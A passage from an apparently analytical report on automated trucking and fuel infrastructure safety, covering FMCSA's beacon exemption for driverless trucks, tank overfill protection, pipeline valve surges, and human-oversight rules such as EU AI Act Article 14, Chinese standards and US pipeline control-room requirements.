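- In Aurora's study, beacons did slightly worse than triangles in five of the eight combinations of road shape and daylight or darkness. The agency had only about 64 minutes of beacon data from the study.
- On the test track, 9 of 12 drivers noticed the truck with beacons after a curve in daylight, compared with 12 of 12 for triangles.
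- Neither study included a truck with no warning device, so drivers may have been reacting to the truck itself.
- People had switched on the lights in both studies, so neither showed that an automated system would do it in time.
- The request covered every driverless truck company in the country, in all weather and with any trailer.

The agency was right about the missing comparison, but it overstated the curve result by calling it significantly worse. If the two devices were equally visible, all three misses would involve the same device about 22 per cent of the time by chance.

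FMCSA's point about distance holds regardless of the studies. At 65 miles an hour, a driver passes a triangle 200 feet behind a truck about two seconds before reaching the trailer. The beacons are on the cab, perhaps 60 feet beyond the trailer's rear. On a straight road their brightness can make up for this, but around a bend they may be hidden until it is too late. Land Line's *The regulation blocking driverless trucks* (2025) describes a proposal from a rival firm, IMAMS, for an illuminated sign above the trailer's rear doors. This would move the warning to the rear of the trailer but would still not alert drivers before the bend.

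### From refusal to exemption

Aurora sued over the refusal. In October 2025 it received a temporary waiver and said it would withdraw the case, according to Land Line's *Aurora says DOT has approved its warning device exemption*. FMCSA renewed the waiver every three months, and the last one ran from 10 July to 9 October 2026.

Aurora applied for a five-year exemption in April 2026. The American Trucking Associations, the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association and Waymo supported it, while truckers' and safety groups opposed it. Infobae's *Estados Unidos autorizó a los camiones sin conductor a prescindir de los* (2026) reported that the agency received 402 comments.

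FMCSA granted the exemption from 7 October 2026 to 7 October 2031. Garner-Bunch (2026), in *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles*, and Cruz (2026), in *U.S. Approves Beacons Instead of Triangles for Certain Level 4 Autonomous Trucks*, set out the conditions:

- The truck must have a Level 4 system and stay within its operational design domain.
- Its beacons must flash amber to the front and rear, meet a brightness standard and have redundant power.
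- They must come on as soon as possible, and within five minutes at most, alongside the hazard lights.
- The operator must report a crash within five days if the beacons were on or should have been, and submit a report every year.
- Other companies can use the exemption if they notify the agency in writing and show that they meet the conditions.

These terms address the 2024 objections about vaguely described equipment, electrical failure and monitoring. They do not limit the exemption to particular companies or places, which the agency had suggested in its refusal. The five-minute limit is also generous for equipment that does not require anyone to walk down the road. At 1,000 vehicles an hour, about 80 could pass a truck before its beacons have to light.

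The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents small trucking businesses, objected that the studies did not cover enough kinds of weather, road and traffic, according to Land Line's *OOIDA pokes holes in driverless truck exemption request* (2026). It also asked how the beacons would work on a truck lying on its side. FMCSA replied that triangles fall over too, that people misplace them, and that it had no data showing beacons fail more often (Land Line's *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light*). The comparison is fair, but a lack of data does not show that beacons are as reliable as triangles. The Truck Safety Coalition had warned that approval would be "regulatory malpractice".

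A van driver, Kostas Giannoulias, has also challenged the earlier waivers in a federal appeals court. He argues that he could meet a stopped Aurora truck on his trips through Texas. The court declined to suspend the waiver on 5 October. He asked it to reconsider the same day, citing internal material that he says came from an Aurora employee. Aurora has asked the court to seal the material.

### Ten hours of use

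In its application, Aurora reported that 34 trucks had driven more than 500,000 miles under the first waiver, from October 2025 to January 2026. Their beacons were lit for nearly ten hours in total without a fault, and no truck was in a collision while stopped with its beacons lit. FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026), the notice of the application, adds that the agency had received no crash reports under the waivers by mid-April.

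The mileage is the less useful figure, because the beacons matter only when a truck has stopped. At most about half of those miles could have been driverless, since Aurora had logged only a little over 250,000 driverless miles between its launch and early 2026.

Ten hours is about 18 minutes per truck. By the rule of three, ten hours without a crash gives an upper bound of 0.3 crashes per hour. Nobody expects a rate near that, so the record can't distinguish a good warning device from a poor one. It is somewhat better evidence that the lights come on, but judging this requires the number of stops, which Aurora's figures in the notice do not include.

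The annual reports should be more informative. At the same rate of stopping, 200 trucks would have their beacons lit for about 235 hours a year. A year without a crash would lower the upper bound on the crash rate to about one per 78 hours of beacon use, which is still weak. FMCSA could learn more from a cheap experiment in which it parks a truck beyond each of several sharp bends and records how drivers react to beacons, triangles and no device.

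The best argument for the exemption is that warning triangles may not do much either. Infobae reported that FMCSA found no evidence that triangles substantially improve other drivers' reaction times. It also found that drivers began to brake or change lanes farther from a truck with beacons. The law requires the alternative to be about as safe as the existing rule, so if triangles help only slightly, beacons need not help much. Beacons also spare people from walking beside fast traffic. The exemption is reasonable for straight motorways, but for sharp bends FMCSA has accepted a risk that neither study measured well.

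### Fuel tankers remain excluded

Aurora's waivers did not allow tank vehicles, and Aurora asked for the exemption to include them. It did not ask to carry loads that would require a human driver to have a hazardous-materials endorsement, so its request would have covered a tanker of milk but not one of petrol or diesel.

Infobae and Cruz both report that the grant excludes hazardous cargo, which rules out fuel deliveries. Neither mentions tank vehicles, and Garner-Bunch reports restrictions on eligible vehicles without listing them, so it is unclear whether tankers may carry harmless liquids. An empty fuel tanker would normally be excluded too, because it must keep its hazard placards until someone cleans out the vapour or refills it with something harmless.

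FMCSA's warning-triangle rule does not ban driverless fuel tankers. The agency has exempted certain trucks, and others must still comply. A company could in theory keep someone aboard a fuel tanker to set out the triangles, though it would lose much of the saving from automation.

### Automatic overfill protection

At a fuel plant, the basic fail-safe device is a shut-off that stops a tank from overflowing even when both the gauge and the operator have failed. It needs its own sensor above the normal working level, its own control circuit and its own way to close a valve or stop a pump. Buncefield had such a device, but staff had unknowingly left it disabled.

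Engineers must mount the sensor low enough to leave room for the fuel that arrives while the flow is stopping. In a tank 25 metres across that receives 900 cubic metres an hour, the fuel level rises about 3 centimetres a minute. If the shut-off takes three minutes, the tank needs 9 centimetres of spare height above the sensor. An alarm that gives a person 15 minutes to respond must be another 46 centimetres lower.

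The international standard IEC 61511 grades such systems by how often they fail when needed:

| Safety integrity level | Failures when needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | Between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 |
| 2 | Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 |

If the normal controls let the fuel level in a tank rise too far once in ten years, and the company will accept one overflow in 1,000 years, the shut-off may fail no more than once in every 100 times it is needed.

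Hidden faults last until the next test, so the chance that the system will fail when needed depends on how often staff test it. If hidden faults occur at a rate of λ a year and tests are T years apart, that chance averages roughly λT/2. A sensor and valve with a combined fault rate of 0.03 a year would fail about once in 67 demands with annual tests and once in 267 with quarterly ones.

The formula assumes that every test leaves the system working. If one test in 50 leaves it disabled until the next, that adds 0.02 to the chance of failure, however often staff test. With quarterly tests, the system would then fail about once in 42 demands, and more frequent testing couldn't bring the chance of failure below one in 50. It would be better to design the system to raise an alarm whenever it is left disabled.

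Loading racks already work this way. The overfill sensor on a truck sends a continuous signal that permits loading, so a broken wire stops the flow. This causes more false stops, which designers can reduce by fitting three sensors and closing the valve only when two agree.

After Buncefield, British regulators and the fuel industry agreed that large petrol tanks should have an automatic shut-off that is separate from the gauge and meets at least safety integrity level 1. American pipeline rules require overfill protection on many tanks built or significantly altered since October 2000. These rules refer to an industry standard, API 2350, which bases the choice of protection on a risk assessment and does not require an automatic shut-off for every tank. An operator can also depart from parts of the standard by explaining in writing why they are unnecessary for safety. A depot with nobody on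 site should have an automatic shut-off even if the rules do not require one.

### When closing a valve is dangerous

A burst pipeline needs valves that can isolate the damaged section. A federal rule adopted in 2022 requires them on most new pipelines at least six inches across, but does not require operators to fit them throughout older pipelines. Operators must close the valves within 30 minutes, counted from when they identify the rupture. At Marshall, identifying the rupture took more than 17 hours, so even a valve that closed one minute later would have made little difference.

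Closing a valve can also raise the pressure behind it, as at Bellingham. For a sudden closure, the rise is

pressure rise = density × speed of the pressure wave × change in flow speed.

Petrol has a density of about 740 kilograms per cubic metre. If it was moving at 1.5 metres a second before it stopped suddenly, and the pressure wave travels at 1,000 metres a second, the pressure rises by about 1.1 million pascals, or 160 pounds per square inch. American rules allow a surge of up to 10 per cent above a pipeline's pressure limit. A line with a limit of 1,000 pounds per square inch that was running at 950 would reach about 1,110, which is above the 1,100 allowed.

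A closure counts as sudden if the valve shuts before the pressure wave has travelled to the far end of the pipe and back. This round trip takes about 40 seconds on a 20-kilometre section. A slower closure produces a smaller surge, but the pressure can still climb if the pumps keep running. A safe shutdown therefore needs the valve to close gradually as the pumps stop, and a relief valve to send excess fuel to a tank with room for it. The pump station has to stop its own pumps at high pressure without waiting for a network command, because the delay could make a routine closure dangerous.

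Shutting down a fuel terminal can leave the stations it supplies without fuel. Suppose those stations hold between one and five days of fuel, spread evenly. A quarter of them would run dry within two days, but managers who looked only at the three-day average would think they had another day. A shut-off that isolates one tank or loading bay is therefore better than one that closes the whole terminal, provided the fault is confined to that part.

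### Measures that contain a cascade

| Measure | What rules require | What is left to companies |
|---|---|---|
| Staged software releases | UN Regulation 156 requires controlled updates and a safe response if one fails, but does not apply in the United States | Releasing to a few trucks first |
| Limits on automated orders | Nothing in the fuel-safety rules described here | Whether to have limits, and who may lift them |
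| Operation without a network | US security directives require major pipelines to be able to run safely if the office network is compromised | Loading trucks without the central order system |
| Backup power | Florida requires fuel terminals to be able to run loading racks on generators for 72 hours | Backup power at many other sites |
| Stocks | EU countries must hold emergency oil stocks, generally at least 90 days of net imports | Most stocks held by American companies |

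A staged release takes time to reveal a fault. Suppose an update makes trucks stop in their lanes once every 10,000 miles. If a company updated its whole fleet of 200 at once, and each truck drove 225,000 miles a year, about 12 trucks would stop on the first day. If it updated only ten trucks first, it would need about five days for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one stop, but it would probably see only a few before halting the release. The trial could miss a fault that appears only during a blackout. Map changes and remote commands also need to be released in stages.

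Urgent security fixes are a difficult exception, because waiting five days leaves the fleet exposed. One compromise is to update within hours but keep part of the fleet parked until the others have run safely.

Automated orders need a lower limit as well as an upper one. A gauge stuck at "full" makes the software order nothing, and the station runs dry without any sign of unusual demand. The software could alert a person whenever an order falls below, say, half of normal sales. Sending fuel automatically instead would risk delivering it to a tank that really is full.

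To keep loading trucks without a network, a terminal needs a recent local copy of its customers and their orders, and a way to record deliveries for later billing. Its earthing and overfill checks should run on equipment at the rack. The company would accept some risk of unpaid or duplicate loads, which it could limit with a daily allowance for each customer. This arrangement would probably have cost Oiltanking's customers much less than two weeks without truck loading.

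Stocks also have to be in a usable form. The American government's main oil reserve is crude, which refineries must turn into fuel before filling stations can sell it. Finished fuel is expensive to store, and a company that pays to store it mostly benefits others. Companies are therefore likely to hold less than the public would want unless a government requires or pays them to hold more.

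## Requirements for human oversight and manual fallback

Some rules require devices that work without anyone deciding to use them, such as a backup brake or a tank shut-off. Others require people to be able to override the automation, answer the fire service or run the plant by hand. Every item in the table is binding except the last, which is advice, but the European and Chinese national rules do not apply yet.

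| Rule | Who must be able to do what | Time allowed | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Overseers can understand, override and stop a high-risk AI system | Not fixed | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| China's GB 44721-2026 | The vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition when it can't continue | None reported | July 2027 |
| Shanghai's testing rules | The company can send staff to a stranded vehicle | 15 minutes to send them | October 2026 |
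| US pipeline control-room rule | Controllers can respond to alarms, and the company can operate the line by hand | None for recognising a leak | In stages from 2011 |
| California's rules | The company can answer emergency services and redirect its fleet | 30 seconds and two minutes | July 2026 |
| Texas's rules | Emergency crews can reach a support specialist | Not fixed | May 2026 |
| Joint guidance on AI in industrial control | Operators can take over from the AI | Not fixed | Published December 2025 |

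### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 14* covers AI systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk. Developers must enable an overseer to understand the system's limits, notice abnormal behaviour, interpret the output and override it. The overseer must also be able to use a stop button, or something similar, to bring the system to a halt "in a safe state". The article sets no response time or staffing level, because the measures must suit each system's risks and autonomy.

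A working stop control would have been useful at Buncefield, where nobody had connected the red button. Article 14 is harder to apply to Marshall. It requires developers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, but Enbridge's staff made the opposite mistake and dismissed correct alarms. They needed help interpreting the alarms. The article also covers this, but only in general terms, and does not specify when a controller should shut down a line.

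The article does not require a manual fallback. A company could stop a system safely and then be unable to work, as Oiltanking was when it lost its loading software.

### Petrol, oil and trucks under the Act

The critical-infrastructure entry in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, but omits petrol, diesel and crude oil (reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*). For digital infrastructure, the explanatory text in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* refers to the annex of the EU's directive on critical entities. That annex also lists oil pipelines, refineries and storage, so lawmakers could easily have included these fuels in the Act's entry.

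The only heating example in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* is a patrol robot in a heating plant, so it is unclear whether a heating-oil depot counts as supplying "heating".

The entry is narrow even for the supplies it lists. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing on the Commission's draft guidelines, explains that the AI system must directly protect the infrastructure from physical harm and that the organisation using it must be a designated critical entity. An AI leak detector on such an organisation's gas pipeline would probably qualify, but the same software on an oil pipeline like the one at Marshall would not, because the entry does not list oil.

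The Commission's examples also leave it unclear whether an alarm that a person acts on is high-risk. Software that detects anomalies in an electricity grid to support shutdown decisions is high-risk, but software that warns the control centre of a coming outage is not, because the operator decides what to do and the grid has other safeguards. A leak alarm could fit either description. Forecasting energy demand is out of scope, so Article 14 would probably not apply to software that orders fuel, even if the list included petrol.

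Some fuel equipment could still come under the Act, which also covers AI safety components in certain regulated products, including equipment for explosive atmospheres such as those at a fuel depot.

The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, according to Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure*. *Article 14* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists 2 August 2028 as the start date for AI in regulated products. McCann FitzGerald notes that Annex III systems in use before 2 December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly or a public authority uses them. A private operator that installs a system in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without meeting Article 14.

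The critical-entities directive can apply to oil companies. If a government designates a company as critical, the company must plan how to recover from an incident and consider alternative supply chains. Such planning could have helped Oiltanking, but the directive does not specify how much fuel a depot must be able to load by hand.

The human oversight requirements in Article 14 of the EU AI Act do not apply directly to automated trucks. The Act leaves oversight to the laws under which European authorities approve vehicle models for sale. The European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. Its 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles lets a remote operator assist a vehicle but not drive it.

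The words "road traffic" in Annex III probably don't change this, because the European Commission's examples are of infrastructure, such as traffic lights and bridges. One example is a traffic-control system whose failure could obstruct ambulances. A Waymo car delayed an ambulance in San Francisco, but a European robotaxi fleet that did the same would probably fall outside the entry.

### China's standard and Shanghai's staffing rules

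China has finalised the standard that was in draft after the Wuhan stoppage. The government published GB 44721-2026 on 30 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*. It requires Level 3 and Level 4 systems in passenger and goods vehicles to drive at least as safely as a competent, attentive person and to perform a minimal-risk manoeuvre when they have to stop driving.

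The clause most relevant to Wuhan covers coping without communications or remote help. 凤凰网 reported it from the June draft, but SESEC's summary of the final version does not mention it. TechNode lists remote assistance among the subjects covered, so some form of the clause probably survived, though its final wording is unconfirmed.

If Apollo Go's cars stopped because they lost their connection, the clause would have helped only if regulators had judged stopping in a middle lane unreasonable. 凤凰网 reported that the cars were already following their own minimal-risk rule. The comparison with a competent driver is a stronger safeguard, because a driver who lost a phone signal on a ring road would keep going.

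If an engineer's command stopped the cars, neither requirement clearly addresses the cause. A Baidu unit helped draft the standard, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*. Companies commonly help write technical standards, but outsiders can't judge whether this one covers the Wuhan fault while Baidu keeps the cause private.

*Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide compiled with the help of language models, summarises Shanghai's more specific staffing rules for tests and demonstrations. A company must normally have one remote safety officer for each vehicle with nobody aboard, but it may ask permission to have one officer for every three vehicles. If a vehicle can't continue, the company must send staff to the scene within 15 minutes.

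Waymo has 70 assistants for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. At one officer for every three vehicles, it would need 1,000 people on duty when every car was running. A staff that size would probably have prevented the San Francisco backlog. Aurora would need 10,000 officers when all 30,000 of its planned trucks were on the road. The 15-minute limit is practical in a city, but sending a mechanic promptly doesn't help much when a truck is two hours from the nearest depot.

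Shanghai also requires a company to suspend a test when the vehicle's data connection to the public monitoring platform fails. If a company complied by stopping every affected vehicle immediately, a network failure could cause a blockage like the one in Wuhan. Letting the vehicles reach a safe stopping place first would avoid this.

The Chinese transport ministry's final guide of December 2023 bans automated vehicles from carrying dangerous goods, including fuel, as the ministry had proposed in a 2022 draft. Under the guide, automated freight trucks should in principle have a safety officer aboard. Shanghai's transport commission also excluded dangerous goods from its 2022 rules for demonstration services.

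### American pipeline control rooms

PHMSA issued a rule on pipeline control rooms in December 2009, after accidents such as Bellingham had drawn attention to controllers' work. It covers companies whose controllers run pipelines through SCADA, and its main requirements are these:

- Alarms: the company must review each month which safety-related points have produced false alarms or have had their alarms switched off, and check the alarm settings every year.
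- Fatigue: schedules must leave controllers enough time off for eight hours of continuous sleep, and the company must limit their working hours.
- Training: controllers must practise responding to abnormal conditions on a simulator or in tabletop exercises.
- Manual operation: the company must test each year a communication plan for operating the pipeline safely by hand, and also test any backup SCADA system.

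Companies did not have to follow the rule until after the Marshall spill in July 2010. A monthly review of false alarms might have shown Enbridge how often its analysts dismissed warnings. In 2017 PHMSA added joint training, which Enbridge had lacked, for controllers and the people they work with. But the rule lets each company decide when an unexplained alarm requires a shutdown. Enbridge already had a ten-minute limit, which its staff exceeded.

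The spills off California in 2021 and Louisiana in 2023 are a better test of the rule because it applied by then. In both cases, controllers kept running or restarting a leaking line for hours. The rule may have prevented other spills, but it evidently doesn't ensure a prompt shutdown.

PHMSA based its proposed penalty against Colonial partly on the manual-operation requirement. However, testing a communication plan is easier than running a pipeline by hand, and a company could test its plan well without learning how much fuel its staff could move manually. At Bellingham, even well-practised staff could not have reached a pump station in time, because the pipe broke about three minutes after the valve closed.

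The rule would not have covered the main failure at Oiltanking either, because federal pipeline safety rules generally exclude equipment used only to transfer fuel between a pipeline and a truck.

### Calls from emergency services

California requires companies with driverless vehicles to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. Each vehicle must have a two-way voice link so that a police officer or firefighter beside it can speak to remote staff. Officials can also send an electronic notice to clear an area, and companies then have two minutes to direct their fleets to leave or avoid that area. The rules set training requirements for remote staff.

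These limits address the long waits on Waymo's hotline in San Francisco. An early notice could have kept more cars away from the substation fire, but it would not have freed cars already waiting for an answer. Picking up a call within 30 seconds is little use if the person who answers can't move the car. According to The News International's *Waymo and Tesla cars rely on remote human operators, not just AI*, Waymo has a separate American team for crashes and contact with police, which should help keep these calls out of the ordinary queue.

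A truck on a motorway may be miles from the next exit when it receives the notice. Although the company can send the instruction within two minutes, the truck may still have to drive through the closed area or stop before it. Dispatchers would therefore need to send the notice early enough for trucks to exit before the closure.

Texas requires companies to give emergency crews a plan that explains how to contact a support specialist while the vehicle is operating, how to move the vehicle, and how to tell whether it is in automated mode. The last of these could have helped the mine workers in Western Australia who misunderstood what two stopped haul trucks were about to do. Texas does not set a response time, which makes the requirement harder to test.

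These contact rules help emergency services reach the company, but after the Cruise crash, the company did not call the emergency services. A company that detects a collision with a person should also have to report it to the emergency services at once, without waiting to establish who caused it.

The industry has begun to write its own practices for remote staff. SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (2026) gives guidance on training, qualifications and assessment. The guidance is voluntary, so its effect depends on whether companies adopt it and let someone check that they follow it.

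### Advice on AI in industrial control

In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, its Australian counterpart and agencies from several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment, such as pumps and valves. The document's advice is not legally binding.

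The agencies advise keeping a person responsible for important decisions, designing the plant so that an AI failure does not disrupt essential work, and making sure operators can bypass the AI. They say large language models in particular almost certainly should not make safety decisions in such plants. They also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails.

None of the pipeline and depot accidents described earlier involved AI, so the advice would not have changed them directly. It is more relevant to a company that wants software to classify leak alarms. To follow the advice, the company could let the model inform the controller but keep an independent limit that slows or stops the pumps if nobody resolves the alarm, so that a model error would not keep a ruptured line open.

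### Approval, monitoring and recovery by hand

A rule can involve a person before an action, while it is under way or after the automation has failed.

| | Approval before each action | Monitoring with a power to stop | Recovery by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Suits decisions that can wait | Fails if harm comes before the person notices | Begins after the automation has stopped |
| Scale | One event can trigger many requests at once | Each person can watch only a few machines | Depends on the number of trained staff at each site |
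| Loss of skill | Approving can become a habit | Staff rarely practise stepping in | Staff need skills they no longer use every day |

Human approval is most useful for slow decisions that are hard to undo, such as restarting a pipeline after a leak alarm or moving a truck after a collision. It can't cover ordinary driving, because if an assistant takes five seconds to reply, a truck at 65 miles an hour travels about 480 feet in that time.

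Approval is also a weak safeguard without evidence. At Marshall, Enbridge's managers approved restarts without sending anyone to inspect the line. A better rule would require specific evidence before approval, such as a report from someone who has inspected the line.

Requiring a second person to approve commands to a whole fleet would take very little effort and could have prevented the Wuhan stoppage if an engineer caused it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act generally requires two people to confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, but it has no similar requirement for a command that stops a hundred cars.

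Human monitoring suits a process that changes slowly and can be stopped safely, such as filling a tank over several hours. Even then, as Bainbridge argued, an automatic alarm has to do most of the monitoring. A remote stop button is less useful for a truck, because pressing it may leave the truck in a live lane. A command to pull over at the next safe place would usually be better.

Only recovery by hand helps once essential software is unavailable. A simple calculation gives the capacity needed. Suppose filling stations hold D days of fuel and staff can make a share m of normal deliveries by hand. The stations' stock falls by 1 − m days' worth of sales each day, so it lasts D ÷ (1 − m) days. To cover an outage of T days, staff need a capacity of at least

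m = 1 − D/T.

With three days' stock, getting through an outage as long as Colonial's five and a half days requires 45 per cent of normal deliveries. An outage as long as Oiltanking's, about 17 days, would require 82 per cent if no other depot could help. If panic buying raises sales by 40 per cent, the requirement for the shorter outage rises from 45 to 85 per cent (1.4 − 3/5.5).

None of the rules described here sets such a figure. A regulator could ask each important depot to state its manual capacity. The depot would then load trucks for a day without its central software, but with the earthing and overfill checks still on. The exercise would measure the capacity and give staff practice.

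### Whether a person should stay in the cab

Truck developers argue that requiring a driver would remove most of the benefit of automation. Driver pay and benefits make up roughly two-fifths of the cost of running an American truck, by industry estimates. Federal rules also limit a driver to 11 hours at the wheel before a ten-hour break. Aurora's 15-hour trip from Fort Worth to Phoenix would therefore take a lone driver at least 25 hours, or require two drivers.

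The industry also argues against onboard supervisors on safety grounds, because a person aboard could die in a crash or interfere with a system that is working properly. Supervision is also unreliable, as Uber's operator showed. Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, has said that a truck on the road must operate safely with or without remote human support, according to JawaPos' *Tesla Akui Robotaxi Masih Dikendalikan Manusia Jarak Jauh, Regulator AS Pertanyakan Transparansi* (2026). If developers can prove that their trucks do this, a permanent supervisor adds little to the driving itself.

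The Teamsters want a trained person to remain aboard heavy automated vehicles. California's legislature passed bills to require this in 2023 and 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. The union's case is partly about jobs, but a driver also does work that the driving system does not, such as noticing a smoking tyre, securing a loose load, warning traffic or helping someone who is hurt. These tasks matter more on a fuel tanker, where a small leak can become a fire.

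Safety groups and independent truckers also distrust the evidence. After the federal exemption for warning beacons, Land Line quoted Todd Spencer, president of the owner-operators' association, as saying the industry "fights tooth and nail against even minimal transparency and accountability". The Truck Safety Coalition called the exemption a "hall pass" to experiment. Spencer's members have a financial interest in keeping drivers, and developers have one in removing them, but the complaint about missing information is justified. According to JawaPos, Missy Cummings told Wired that companies withhold how often their vehicles need help because the number would show that the systems are not fully capable.

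The TuSimple crash offers evidence both for and against requiring a person in the cab. Someone in the cab engaged the system before it was ready, and the safety driver then took over the steering. A person aboard is most useful while software is new and such faults are more likely, but supervises less reliably after months of uneventful trips. This favours a temporary requirement for each new route or major software change over a permanent one.

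To end that period, a developer could be required to publish every case in which the driver intervened, with an independent reviewer's judgement of what would have happened otherwise. The developer would also need to show who will do the driver's other work. For general freight, inspections at the depot and a roadside crew may be enough. A tanker would also need equipment to detect a leak and a trained person close enough to respond before the leak caught fire.
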